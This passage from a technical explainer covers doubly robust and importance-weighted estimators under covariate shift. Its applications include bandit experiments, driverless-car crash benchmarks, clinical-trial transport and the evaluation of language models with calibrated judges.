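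| Doubly robust, crude model, both ratios known | 0.0102 | 2,200 |
| Weighting, both ratios counted | 0.0099 | 2,300 |
| Efficiency bound | 0.0099 | 2,300 |

As before, counting w corrects for luck in the coin tosses, and counting r similarly corrects for luck in the mix of logged inputs.

An outcome model removes much of the same variation, so the doubly robust estimator can reach the bound whether the logging probabilities are known or estimated. With the crude model, it comes close to the bound here, but so does dividing by the sum of the weights, which needs no outcome model and, if the ratios are known, no target sample. In this example, the doubly robust estimator is therefore useful mainly because it protects against a wrong density ratio, and less because it adds precision.

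These results apply to large samples. A referee objected that Kato and colleagues stated the theorems on the weighting estimators informally and omitted the smoothness conditions the theorems need. When the inputs are medical histories instead of just two kinds, the probabilities can't be found by counting, and estimating them introduces errors.

### The first experiments

Kato and colleagues tested the estimator on public classification datasets, with 800 samples, three logging policies and 20 repetitions for each setting. They treated each class label as an action, as earlier comparisons had done, so they knew the true value of the target policy.

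The most informative comparison is between the doubly robust estimator and weighting that also uses a fitted density ratio. On Vehicle, which has four classes, the doubly robust estimator's error was between 0.019 and 0.037, depending on the logging policy, while weighting's was between 0.23 and 0.58. But on SatImage, which has six classes, weighting had lower errors under all three logging policies: 0.045, 0.093 and 0.022, compared with 0.107, 0.096 and 0.154 for the doubly robust estimator. Weighting also had lower errors in all three settings on PenDigits, which has ten classes.

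A poor outcome model is one possible reason. With 800 samples and ten actions, the model has few examples from which to learn each action's reward, and the weights magnify its prediction errors. Zhu's experiments, described in the previous section, showed a similar pattern without a change in population. The very large errors of weighting on Vehicle suggest a different problem, that the fitted weights added up to far too much or too little.

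If so, dividing by the sum of the weights should have helped. But in the supplementary results, the normalised doubly robust estimator did much worse than the original, which a referee called counterintuitive. The referee also thought 800 samples was very few and asked for tests at several sample sizes, since one size can't show whether the errors shrink as the theory predicts. The same referee criticised the kernel regressions used in some of the competing methods as likely to perform badly. Vehicle has only 846 cases, so its 20 repetitions must have reused much of the same data. The experiments show that the estimator can work very well, but they don't support using it by default with a sample this small.

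### A larger test with a different outcome model

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* that extreme combined weights make the 2020 estimator's correction noisy, and that its outcome model does not account for the change in inputs. They propose using the robust regression from the previous section with the combined weight in place of the policy ratio. In the running example, the prediction would move most towards its default for hard inputs with b, whose combined weight is 6.

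They tested this on nine classification datasets, combining ten logging policies with several target policies and ways of shifting the inputs, for 1,260 conditions in all. They grouped the estimators by outcome model. Each group with an outcome model contained the direct method, the doubly robust estimator and a normalised doubly robust estimator, and the best of the three represented the group. The table shows how often each group had the smallest error.

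| Group | Weights known | Weights estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised weighting, no outcome model | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression, no adjustment for shift | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, adjusted for the policy only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, adjusted for policy and inputs | 607 | 161 |

With known weights, adjusting the outcome model for both changes was most often the best method. With estimated weights, it was best only 161 times, while the version that ignored the change in inputs was best 690 times. Guo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the density ratio, which is harder to estimate than the logging probabilities and makes training the outcome model unstable. The density ratio for target inputs is almost never known, so the results with estimated weights are more relevant in practice.

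The comparison has some limits. Selecting the best of three estimators after seeing the results favours every group over plain weighting, which had a single entry. The counts also don't measure by how much a group won. (As printed, the formulas average the predictions over the logged inputs, which would give the value on the old population. This is probably a slip of notation.)

In tests where only the policy changed, Guo and colleagues compared the robust direct method with its normalised doubly robust version, which adds a weighted correction. When the logging policy gave one action a probability of 0.91, the doubly robust version performed better in 30 conditions and the direct method in 6. At a probability of 0.99, each performed better in 18. The correction became less useful as the weights became more extreme, although an uncorrected model is also most likely to be wrong in those conditions.

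### Fitting one weight instead of two

Since only the product of the two ratios enters the estimator, one of the referees asked why anyone should fit them separately. Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a way to fit the product directly, as part of a general method for averages that depend on a regression. For a policy's value, the combined weight is the function α(a, x) that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_0}\big[\alpha(a,x)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\alpha(a,x)\Big].$$

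This is the least-squares objective from the section on ratio fitting, applied to input-action pairs. We can estimate the first term from the log and the second from the target inputs, using the known target policy. The objective contains neither the density ratio nor the logging probabilities. In the running example, the part for easy inputs with action a is 0.4α² − 0.8α, which is smallest at α = 1. The part for hard inputs with action b is 0.1α² − 1.2α, which is smallest at α = 6. The best weight is zero for the two pairs that the target policy never produces.

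Chernozhukov and colleagues write α as a sum of many features and penalise large coefficients. This avoids dividing by a small estimated probability, which can produce huge weights. They cross-fit by splitting only the log, and use all the target inputs to fit every version of α. One drawback is that the penalty shrinks large weights, as in the earlier least-squares example, where it reduced the hard weight from 3 to 2. Another is that fitting the product from scratch ignores the exact logging probabilities when a randomised trial supplies them.

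The bias is again the average product of the error in α and the error in the outcome model. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove this for any quantity that depends linearly on the regression, so the method can also estimate quantities such as the average effect of one more year of education in a new population. Their large-sample theory assumes that the true combined weight is bounded.

Researchers have begun using similar estimators to evaluate language models. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines human ratings with ratings from language models that imitate human raters, and corrects for differences between the people who gave ratings and the population of interest.

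### Choosing a policy for the new population

An estimator of policy value can also be used to choose between policies. Kato and colleagues compute the doubly robust estimate for every policy in a given class and select the policy with the highest estimate. They then bound how far its true value on the target population can fall below that of the best policy in the class.

If the class contains every possible policy, the change in population doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy takes the best action at each input, and covariate shift leaves the rewards at each input unchanged. In the running example, that policy takes a on easy inputs and b on hard ones, whatever the mix. But if a regulator requires the same action for everyone, the best choice changes. Action a is better on the source population, where it earns 0.76 and b earns 0.66, while b is better on the target population,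 where it earns 0.58 and a earns 0.48. The shift matters here because a restricted policy, like a misspecified predictor, has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others.

Uncorrected estimates of policies' values can be biased and still rank the policies correctly, so a referee asked Kato and colleagues to compare their method with a policy learned on the old population without correction.

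Liu and colleagues used the same kind of estimator in a method for choosing between treatment and no treatment. They tested it on simulated data with 512 logged cases, 2,048 target inputs and three characteristics per person. Over 50 trials, the average reward on the target population was 455 for policies chosen with the direct method, 477 for those chosen by weighting, and 490 for those chosen with the doubly robust estimator. The best possible policy would have had an average reward of about 496.

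Weighting also varied much more between trials, with a standard deviation of 29, compared with less than 1 for each of the other two. The simulation's design helps explain this. The target inputs had twice the variance of the source inputs, so the source was 0.71 times as wide as the target, which is exactly the threshold at which the second moment of the true density ratio becomes infinite. The efficiency bound is then infinite too, so the theorem that the doubly robust estimator reaches this bound can't explain its good result. A more likely reason is that the outcomes had little random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on rewards in the hundreds, so the model's predictions left little error for the large weights to magnify.

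A second test used records of American communities, with those in New Jersey as the source and other states as the target. Policies from the direct method scored 47.8, those from weighting 50.0 and those from the doubly robust estimator 60.5, out of a possible 60.9. The communities' characteristics were real, but Liu and colleagues simulated the treatments and outcomes.

All of these methods need a sample of target inputs before the new policy begins. No such sample exists when people change their inputs in response to the policy, as loan applicants might if they learned which characteristics a lender rewards. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) considers this case. Its estimator starts from people's original characteristics and models how they would respond. It keeps the doubly robust form, but its weights must account for the change in people's behaviour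 as well as the change in actions. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, relax a different assumption by combining logs from several populations whose rewards may differ.

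## Use in road safety comparisons and clinical trials

Researchers in road safety and medicine apply importance weights to real records, usually under other names. In road safety, they reweight human crash rates to match the miles that driverless cars cover. In medicine, they reweight the participants in a randomised trial to match the patients who would receive the treatment.

### A human benchmark for driverless cars

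Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage. A city's human crash rate is an average over everyone's miles, but the taxis do more of their driving in dense districts and late at night, conditions in which people crash more often. Comparing the taxis' crash rate directly with the human rate would confuse how well the taxis drive with where and when they drive.

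Here, human miles are the source, the fleet's miles are the target, and human drivers are the logging policy. The fleet's crash rate on its own miles is already recorded. We need to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on those miles, which requires the density ratio but no policy ratio.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide all driving into slices, such as small areas of a city. Let c_s be the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed in slice s, and m_s the human miles there, so that the human crash rate in the slice is c_s/m_s. The *dynamic benchmark* averages these rates using the fleet's share of miles in each slice, f_s^W. If M is the total of human miles and f_s^H is the human share in slice s, then m_s = M f_s^H, and

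$$\text{benchmark}=\sum_s f^W_s\,\frac{c_s}{m_s}=\sum_s \frac{c_s}{M}\cdot\frac{f^W_s}{f^H_s}.$$

The last factor, the density ratio, is the slice's share of target (fleet) miles divided by its share of source (human) miles. It weights each human crash, so crashes count for more in slices where the fleet does a larger share of its driving than humans do. Without this factor, the sum would be the ordinary human crash rate, total crashes divided by total miles.

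The figures that Chen and colleagues give for San Francisco by time of day show the calculation:

| Time of day | Fleet miles | Human miles | Density ratio | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.43 | 0.99 |
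| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.68 | 1.25 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the fleet's shares, is about 1.08. Chen and colleagues report 1.07, presumably from unrounded figures. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the adjustment is 1.16. Because the second moment of these weights is only 1.33 and human crashes are plentiful, the benchmark's accuracy depends more on how well the slices describe the driving than on variance.

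### Adjusting for place, then for time

The team adjusted for location using cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, human drivers' crashes from 2022 and 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. The table shows the adjusted crash rate for human drivers divided by the unadjusted rate, with 90% intervals.

| County | Police-reported crash | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death | Death |
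|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.32 (1.25–1.40) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.12 (1.09–1.14) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 1.24 (1.18–1.30) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

In San Francisco, this adjustment raises the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The benchmark is called "dynamic" because the adjustment changes as the service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the multiplier was below 1. It rose above 1 as the taxis moved into the north-east of the city. Around Phoenix, the multiplier was 1.01 for an early fleet confined to the suburb of Chandler and 1.14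 for the later fleet that also served the centre.

Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together, because they had mileage by hour only for San Francisco in 2016. In 2026, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled this gap in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. They compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in four counties. Human drivers with the fleet's mix of places, days and hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall population. The fleet's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% below this adjusted benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%), and its rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury was 90% below.

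An 82% reduction means that the fleet's rate is 18% of the adjusted rate. If the adjusted rate is 1.41 to 1.71 times the unadjusted rate, the fleet's rate is 25% to 31% of the unadjusted rate, so the reduction would have been 69% to 75% without reweighting.

The hours after midnight have the largest weights. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, people do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 am, while the fleet does four times that share, or 6%. Human crash rates in those hours are 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Raising the share of driving in those hours from 1.5% to 6% would increase the average human crash rate by only 5% to 24%, so most of the adjustment must come from location and other hours.

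Everyone who wrote the two studies works for Waymo, which benefits from a high human benchmark. But the company publishes the data behind the adjustment for place, including human crashes and both sets of miles for each cell, so outsiders can recompute it.

### What the slices leave out

Slice weights are correct only if, within each slice, human drivers would crash at the same rate on the fleet's miles as on their own. Chen and colleagues warn that coarse slices can hide differences between streets, and they expect this to pull the benchmark towards the unadjusted rate. Weather could bias the benchmark in the other direction, because the human record includes crashes in the heaviest fog and rain, when the taxis stop. Such weather is uncommon in these cities, so the effect is probably small.

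Drivers also vary by hour, and part of the high human crash rate at 2 am reflects drunk and tired drivers rather than harder streets. The adjusted benchmark is still the right one for estimating how the people who now drive at those hours would have done on the fleet's miles. But the benchmark is too high if a passenger's alternative to a driverless taxi is a sober taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover a wide enough range of outcomes for that comparison.

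Human mileage is another weak point, because it is estimated from traffic counts on a sample of roads. The data Chen and colleagues used had no separate counts for local roads. Any error in the mileage distorts the crash rate. Official figures for the Phoenix area, for example, show human miles falling from 24.3 billion in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024. The number of vehicles in police-reported crashes barely changed, so the crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In the San Francisco area, recorded miles rose by 29% and the crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03.

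Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report those figures in *Rise of the machines* and suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

### The insurers' comparison

Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even very minor contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

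They excluded motorways but did not adjust for time of day or for location within a city. Nor did they reweight the cities. Their figures let us do this by treating each city as a slice:

| City | Fleet miles | Human miles | Density ratio | Human crash rate | Fleet crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 56% | 43% | 1.3 | 4.63 | 1.10 |
| San Francisco | 32% | 12% | 2.7 | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| Los Angeles | 10% | 41% | 0.25 | 4.01 | 1.16 |
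| Austin | 1% | 4% | 0.26 | 3.48 | 3.60 |

The reweighted human rate is 3.84 per million miles, which makes the fleet's rate 67% lower instead of 68%. If we use each combination of city and year as a slice, the human rate is 4.12 and the reduction is 69%. The overall result therefore hardly depends on the mix of cities. Austin's rate is based on only two fleet crashes.

The fleet's advantage is much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, possibly because the recorded human crash rate in San Francisco is too low. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage, and the company has stopped displaying comparisons based on all police-reported crashes. Waymo benefits from this explanation, but the state's own documentation, which Chen and colleagues quote, confirms that some agencies report few of these crashes or none.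 The state requires agencies to report injury crashes, and for those the reduction in San Francisco calculated from the institute's figures is 76%, though this is based on only five fleet crashes.

The two sources differ far more in the human crash rate than in the reduction. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's website gives a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while the institute's rate is 1.27, a 5.3-fold difference. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies its rate by 1.47, and its adjustment for location multiplied the rate by another 1.38 in 2024. Together, these adjustments account for a factor of about 2. The rest must come from other differences, such as the institute's use of a larger area that includes Oakland.

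Across all cities, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is about 2.5 times the institute's. But Waymo also counts about 2.4 times as many injury crashes per mile for its own fleet as the institute does, because it includes every alleged injury. These differences largely cancel in the comparison, so the estimated reductions are similar, at 82% and 81%. The studies are not fully independent, since the institute had to use Waymo's mileage and the operators' own crash reports.

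*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The difference remained when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the driverless fleet's driving conditions. This fits an earlier Waymo study that adjusted for place, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), in which single-vehicle crashes were among the types with rates significantly lower than the human benchmarks. The mix of crash types cannot be used to tell whether the fleet crashes less often overall.

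Jang also measured the effect of driverless cars often traveling empty, which no slice captures. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. But they cannot explain most of the reduction in crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's figures for 271.3 million miles, adjusted for place but not time, show 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for crashes with injuries.

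### Carrying a trial's result to other patients

A randomised trial gives a sound estimate of a treatment's effect among the trial's participants, who may differ from the patients who would later be treated. Suppose that a and b in the running example are treatments, and that easy and hard inputs are mild and severe cases. As in the previous section, a does better on average in the trial (76% against 66%), but b does better in the target population (58% against 48%). Choosing the treatment with the better trial average would therefore give the target population the worse treatment, even though the trial's results are correct for each kind of patient.

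Repeating the trial in the new population would measure the effect there directly, but *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* lists money, time and ethics among the obstacles. Researchers can instead *transport* the result by reweighting the participants, using the classifier method described earlier to estimate the density ratio. They fit a participation model, usually a logistic regression, of the probability e(x) that a person with characteristics x belongs to the trial and not to a sample from the target population. They then weight each participant by (1 − e(x))/e(x), the inverse of the odds of participation, and compare the weighted average outcomes of the two treatment groups. The relative size of the two samples scales every weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights.

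The model needs fewer characteristics if we want only the difference between two treatments. A characteristic that raises the success rate by 10 points under both treatments does not affect the difference, though it does affect the value of each treatment. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* applies this when it reweights a trial in Zambia and South Africa to match national survey samples. It uses only characteristics that differed between the samples and were also likely to change the treatment's effect. It then multiplies the participation weights by weights for the assigned treatment, which gives the combined weight, and by weights for dropping out, which account for missing outcomes.

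### The 1996 HIV trial

Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart (2010) gave an influential early example in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*. The trial enrolled 1,156 American adults with HIV in 1996 and compared a new combination of drugs with an older, largely ineffective one. The target population was the roughly 54,000 people who the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated were infected in the United States in 2006. Cole and Stuart modelled trial participation using age, sex and race.

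Among the participants, the new drugs cut the rate of AIDS or death to 0.51 times the rate under the old ones, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.77. After weighting, the ratio was 0.57, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.00. The benefit was slightly smaller in the target population, but the change is well within the margin of error. The weights also made the interval about 30% wider on a logarithmic scale, roughly as much as discarding two fifths of the participants would.

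Weighting cannot represent patients whom a trial's entry rules exclude, because they have zero probability of participating. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, a later paper on such weights, cites findings that the entry rules of some HIV trials would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in one American cohort.

### Odds or probabilities

Some researchers weight by 1/e(x) instead of by the inverse odds. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control*, which carries over a trial of reducing blood-pressure drugs in older adults, uses 1/e(x) multiplied by the participants' share of the pooled data. Call that share α. By the formula for the classifier method, this weight equals

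$$\frac{\alpha}{e(x)}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,r(x).$$

This weighting makes the participants resemble the pooled data, which include them, rather than the target population alone. With equal samples in the running example, the weights would be 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3, and severe cases would make up 40% of the weighted trial instead of 60%. The difference is negligible if the target sample is much larger than the trial, as in Cole and Stuart's data, where participants would be only about 2% of the pool.

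The blood-pressure study also raises participation probabilities below 1% to 1%, so no weight can exceed 100α. This limit is a generous 50 if the samples are equal in size. But if participants are only 2% of the pool, the limit is 2, which would cut even the moderate weight of 3 for severe cases. A large target sample therefore solves one problem but makes a fixed floor on the probabilities much more restrictive.

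### Adding an outcome model

In *Extending Inferences from a Randomized Trial to a New Target Population*, Issa Dahabreh and colleagues (2020) combine the participation weights with a model of the outcomes under each treatment. Their doubly robust estimator has the form described in the previous section, applied once to the policy "give everyone a" and once to "give everyone b". Only one of the two models, participation or outcome, has to be right.

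The earlier crude outcome model predicts 0.76 for a and 0.66 for b, whatever the severity. The weighted corrections for the target population are −0.28 and −0.08, and adding them gives estimates of 0.48 and 0.58, which restores the correct ranking. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, lists weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimators among the common methods.

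### What each case can check

The road studies calculate the density ratio by dividing measured shares of miles, so they don't need to model it. Their errors come from coarse slices and poor mileage data. Trial researchers usually have too many characteristics to count people in every combination, so they model participation, and their weights depend on the form of that model. They can check the model by comparing the weighted participants with the target sample, as the HIV-prevention study did for each characteristic. The same check would reveal nothing in the road studies, because the weighting automatically makes the share of human miles in each slice match the fleet's.

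A more useful test for the road studies is to adjust for another factor and see whether the benchmark changes. Adjusting for place alone raised the human injury-crash rate by 19% to 38%, depending on the county. Adjusting for place and time raised it by 41% to 71% across the later study's results. The periods and counties differ, but the size of the change suggests that better data on streets or trips could change the benchmark again, in either direction.

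The road studies have an advantage because they observe the fleet's crashes directly on the target miles and have to transport only the human crash rate. With a new treatment, the outcomes for both the treated and control groups usually come from the trial, so both have to be transported.

If patients in the target population already receive one of the treatments, trial researchers can check the weighted estimate for that treatment against real outcomes. Suppose doctors there give everyone treatment a. The weighted success rate of a in the trial should then match the rate in their records, 48% in the example. A weighted rate of 60% would point to a missing characteristic, a bad participation model, or a difference in care or in how the two sources record success. A match would support the estimate for a but would not prove the one for b, because some unmeasured characteristic might affect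 only how patients respond to b.

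## Sequences of decisions and generated text

Every example so far has involved one decision per case. A doctor who adjusts a dose each week makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next visit. A language model builds a response one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reweighting still works in principle, but the weight of a whole sequence is a product of many ratios, and the weight's second moment can grow exponentially with the sequence's length.

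### Weights that multiply

Let the *state* sₜ be what the decision-maker knows at step t, so that it plays the role of the input. The weight of a logged sequence of T steps is

$$W=r(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Only the starting state needs a density ratio. For later states, we assume that a given action in a given state leads to each next state with the same probability under either policy, so those probabilities cancel.

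If the steps are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the product of their importance ratios is the one-step second moment raised to the power T, the number of steps, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey of such ratios across the sciences. A one-step second moment of 1.1 therefore becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps, and a log of 14,000 sequences gives roughly as much information as one sequence collected under the target policy. Even a small change of policy can produce a one-step second moment of 1.1. For example, the logging policy might choose between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy picks one of them 66% of the time.

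The exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the less pessimistic guide to sample size described earlier, also grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the same two policies, it is about 160 after 100 steps and 26,000 after 200.

### Weighting each step separately

A reward at step t cannot depend on actions taken later. The later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before, so we can leave them out without introducing bias:

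$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^T W_{i,t}\,y_{i,t},\qquad W_{i,t}=r(s_{i,1})\prod_{u\le t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,u}\mid s_{i,u})}{\pi_0(a_{i,u}\mid s_{i,u})}.$$

With a one-step second moment of 1.1, the second moment of the weight is 2.6 on the tenth reward, 117 on the fiftieth, and 14,000 on the hundredth. Per-step weighting therefore helps when rewards arrive early, but not when the only reward comes at the end, such as whether the patient recovered. It also estimates only sums of rewards. The chance that a total exceeds some threshold depends on the whole sequence, so estimating it still requires the full product.

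### Ratios of state distributions

Many histories can lead to the same state. If the future depends only on the current state and action, there is no need to give those histories different weights. Averaging the product over all of them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_t\mid s_t,a_t\big]=\frac{d^{\pi}_t(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_0}_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

where d is how often a policy reaches that state and takes that action at step t. Averaging can never raise the second moment. If the process settles into a stable pattern, a single ratio of long-run frequencies can replace the product at every step.

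Suppose that actions in the running example affect which input comes next. In the long run, 80% of inputs are easy under the logging policy, but only 40% are under the target policy. Multiplying the input ratio by the action ratio gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for easy inputs with a, and 3 × 2 = 6 for hard inputs with b. These are the same combined weights as before, but now the target policy itself causes the covariate shift. Their second moment is 4 regardless of sequence length.

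This makes the ratio harder to estimate, because nobody has a sample of the states that the target policy would reach. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, work forward through the log instead. Every sequence begins with weight 1. At each step, they choose new weights w so that, for every function f in a chosen class,

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_t^{(i)} f\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big)\approx\frac1n\sum_i w_{t-1}^{(i)}\sum_a\pi\big(a\mid s_t^{(i)}\big)\,f\big(s_t^{(i)},a\big).$$

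The right-hand side applies the previous weights to the states that followed, with the target policy choosing the action there. Li and Jiang proved that the error in the policy value is at most the sum of the mismatches in this equation plus a noise term proportional to the root-mean-square weight. The proof requires the class to contain the target policy's true expected future reward as a function of state and action, but it does not require the weights to match the true ratio.

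Using state distributions requires the stronger assumption that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A medical record that omits an earlier treatment would not meet this assumption. Chen and colleagues point out that the long-run version also can't be used to answer questions about particular sequences. It can estimate how often patients are ill in an average week, but not how many ever relapse.

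This approach does not help with generated text. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the state has to be the text so far. Only one history leads to any given text, so there is nothing to average over, and the ratio is again the full product of per-token ratios.

### A test on 4,961 prompts

For a language model, the prompt is the input and the whole response is the action. The policy ratio is a product with one factor for each token in the response, so it often has several hundred factors. To calculate it, one feeds the logged response to each model and reads off the probability of each successive token.

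Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether such weights can rank models. They drew 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute all the probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt:

- the logging policy, which was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model with standard instructions
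- a near-copy, with the same model and instructions but a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with different instructions
- a misleading policy, the 70B model with instructions to confuse the user

Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's rating of each response, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the truth and used GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, as the judge. To calibrate the judge, they fitted a rising curve to logged responses with both ratings, which converts the judge's rating into the expected GPT-5 rating. Another version also used response length, since language-model judges tend to favour long answers.

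They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and with five shares of responses labelled by GPT-5, repeating each combination 50 times. The table shows seven of the estimators. The ranking figures cover all five policies, but the error figures exclude the misleading one.

| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, normalised | 38% | 0.160 |
| Weighting, stabilised | 47% | 0.025 |
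| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised, using length | 94% | 0.026 |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 91% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 92% | 0.022 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge using length | 94% | 0.026 |

Weighting ranked the pairs no better than guessing, which would get half of them right. The doubly robust estimators did well only because they also used fresh responses from the target policy, and the weighted correction did not improve their accuracy.

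Most of the advantage in ranking came from fresh responses, since even the uncalibrated judge ranked 91% of pairs correctly. Calibration mattered more for estimating the values. Without it, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of the 50 repetitions.

Scoring fresh responses requires running the new model. For text, this is usually cheap, and grading is the expensive part. With about 5,000 prompts and 5% of responses labelled, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Grading cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 rate everything.

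The raw effective sample sizes were a clear warning for three of the four target policies, but after stabilising, all four looked healthy:

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | After stabilising | Share of log typical of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

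### Checking the judge on a small labelled sample

The calibration curve comes from the logging policy's responses, and it may be wrong for another policy. If y is the true rating and f the calibrated one, the target policy's value is exactly

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[y-f].$$

The bias therefore depends only on the average of y − f. Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting true ratings for 50 to 200 of each target policy's responses, testing whether this average is zero, and, if it isn't, either recalibrating for that policy or not reporting its value.

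The near-copy, the larger model and the policy with different instructions passed. The misleading policy failed because the judge rated its responses 0.31 too high on average. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini also failed when it judged its own answers, overrating them by 0.065.

Landesberg and Narayan give about 0.48 as the misleading policy's value after correction, but this is probably the judge's estimate before correction. If 0.48 were the corrected value, the judge's estimate would have been 0.79, above the roughly 0.75 of the other policies. With the worst policy ranked first, the judge could have ordered at most 60% of pairs correctly. The true value is therefore more likely to be about 0.17.

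Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, so the test could easily miss a bias of 0.03. A bias of that size would be enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

### Why weighting failed

Landesberg and Narayan's main explanation is that the log seldom contains responses typical of the target policy. Let T be a set of prompt–response pairs that contains a share α of the target policy's output and a share β of the log. They prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate from n records is at least

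$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the rating for any fixed response in T, and χ² measures how much the target and the log differ *within* T. The factor α/√β arises because the weights in T must average α/β, so they contribute at least β(α/β)² = α²/β to the second moment. To define T, Landesberg and Narayan leave out the 10% of the target policy's responses with the lowest average log-probability per token, so α = 0.9. The last column of the table above gives β.

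For the larger model, β is 0.19, so α/√β is 2.1; for the other two dissimilar policies, α/√β is 1.3 and 1.8. Landesberg and Narayan report total inflation factors from 24 to 61 for these three policies. The scarcity of typical responses explains a factor of about 2 at most, so the rest must come from uneven weights within the typical set. The policy with different instructions has the largest total, although half of the log is typical of it.

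The bound also assumes exact weights, so it doesn't apply to the stabilised ones, which fail because of bias. The stabilising procedure replaces each response's weight with one that depends only on the judge's rating. It fits one rising and one falling curve, can also include a constant weight of 1, and mixes these to minimise variance. The mixing step doesn't penalise bias, so it favours nearly equal weights, which make the estimate for every policy close to the average rating in the log.

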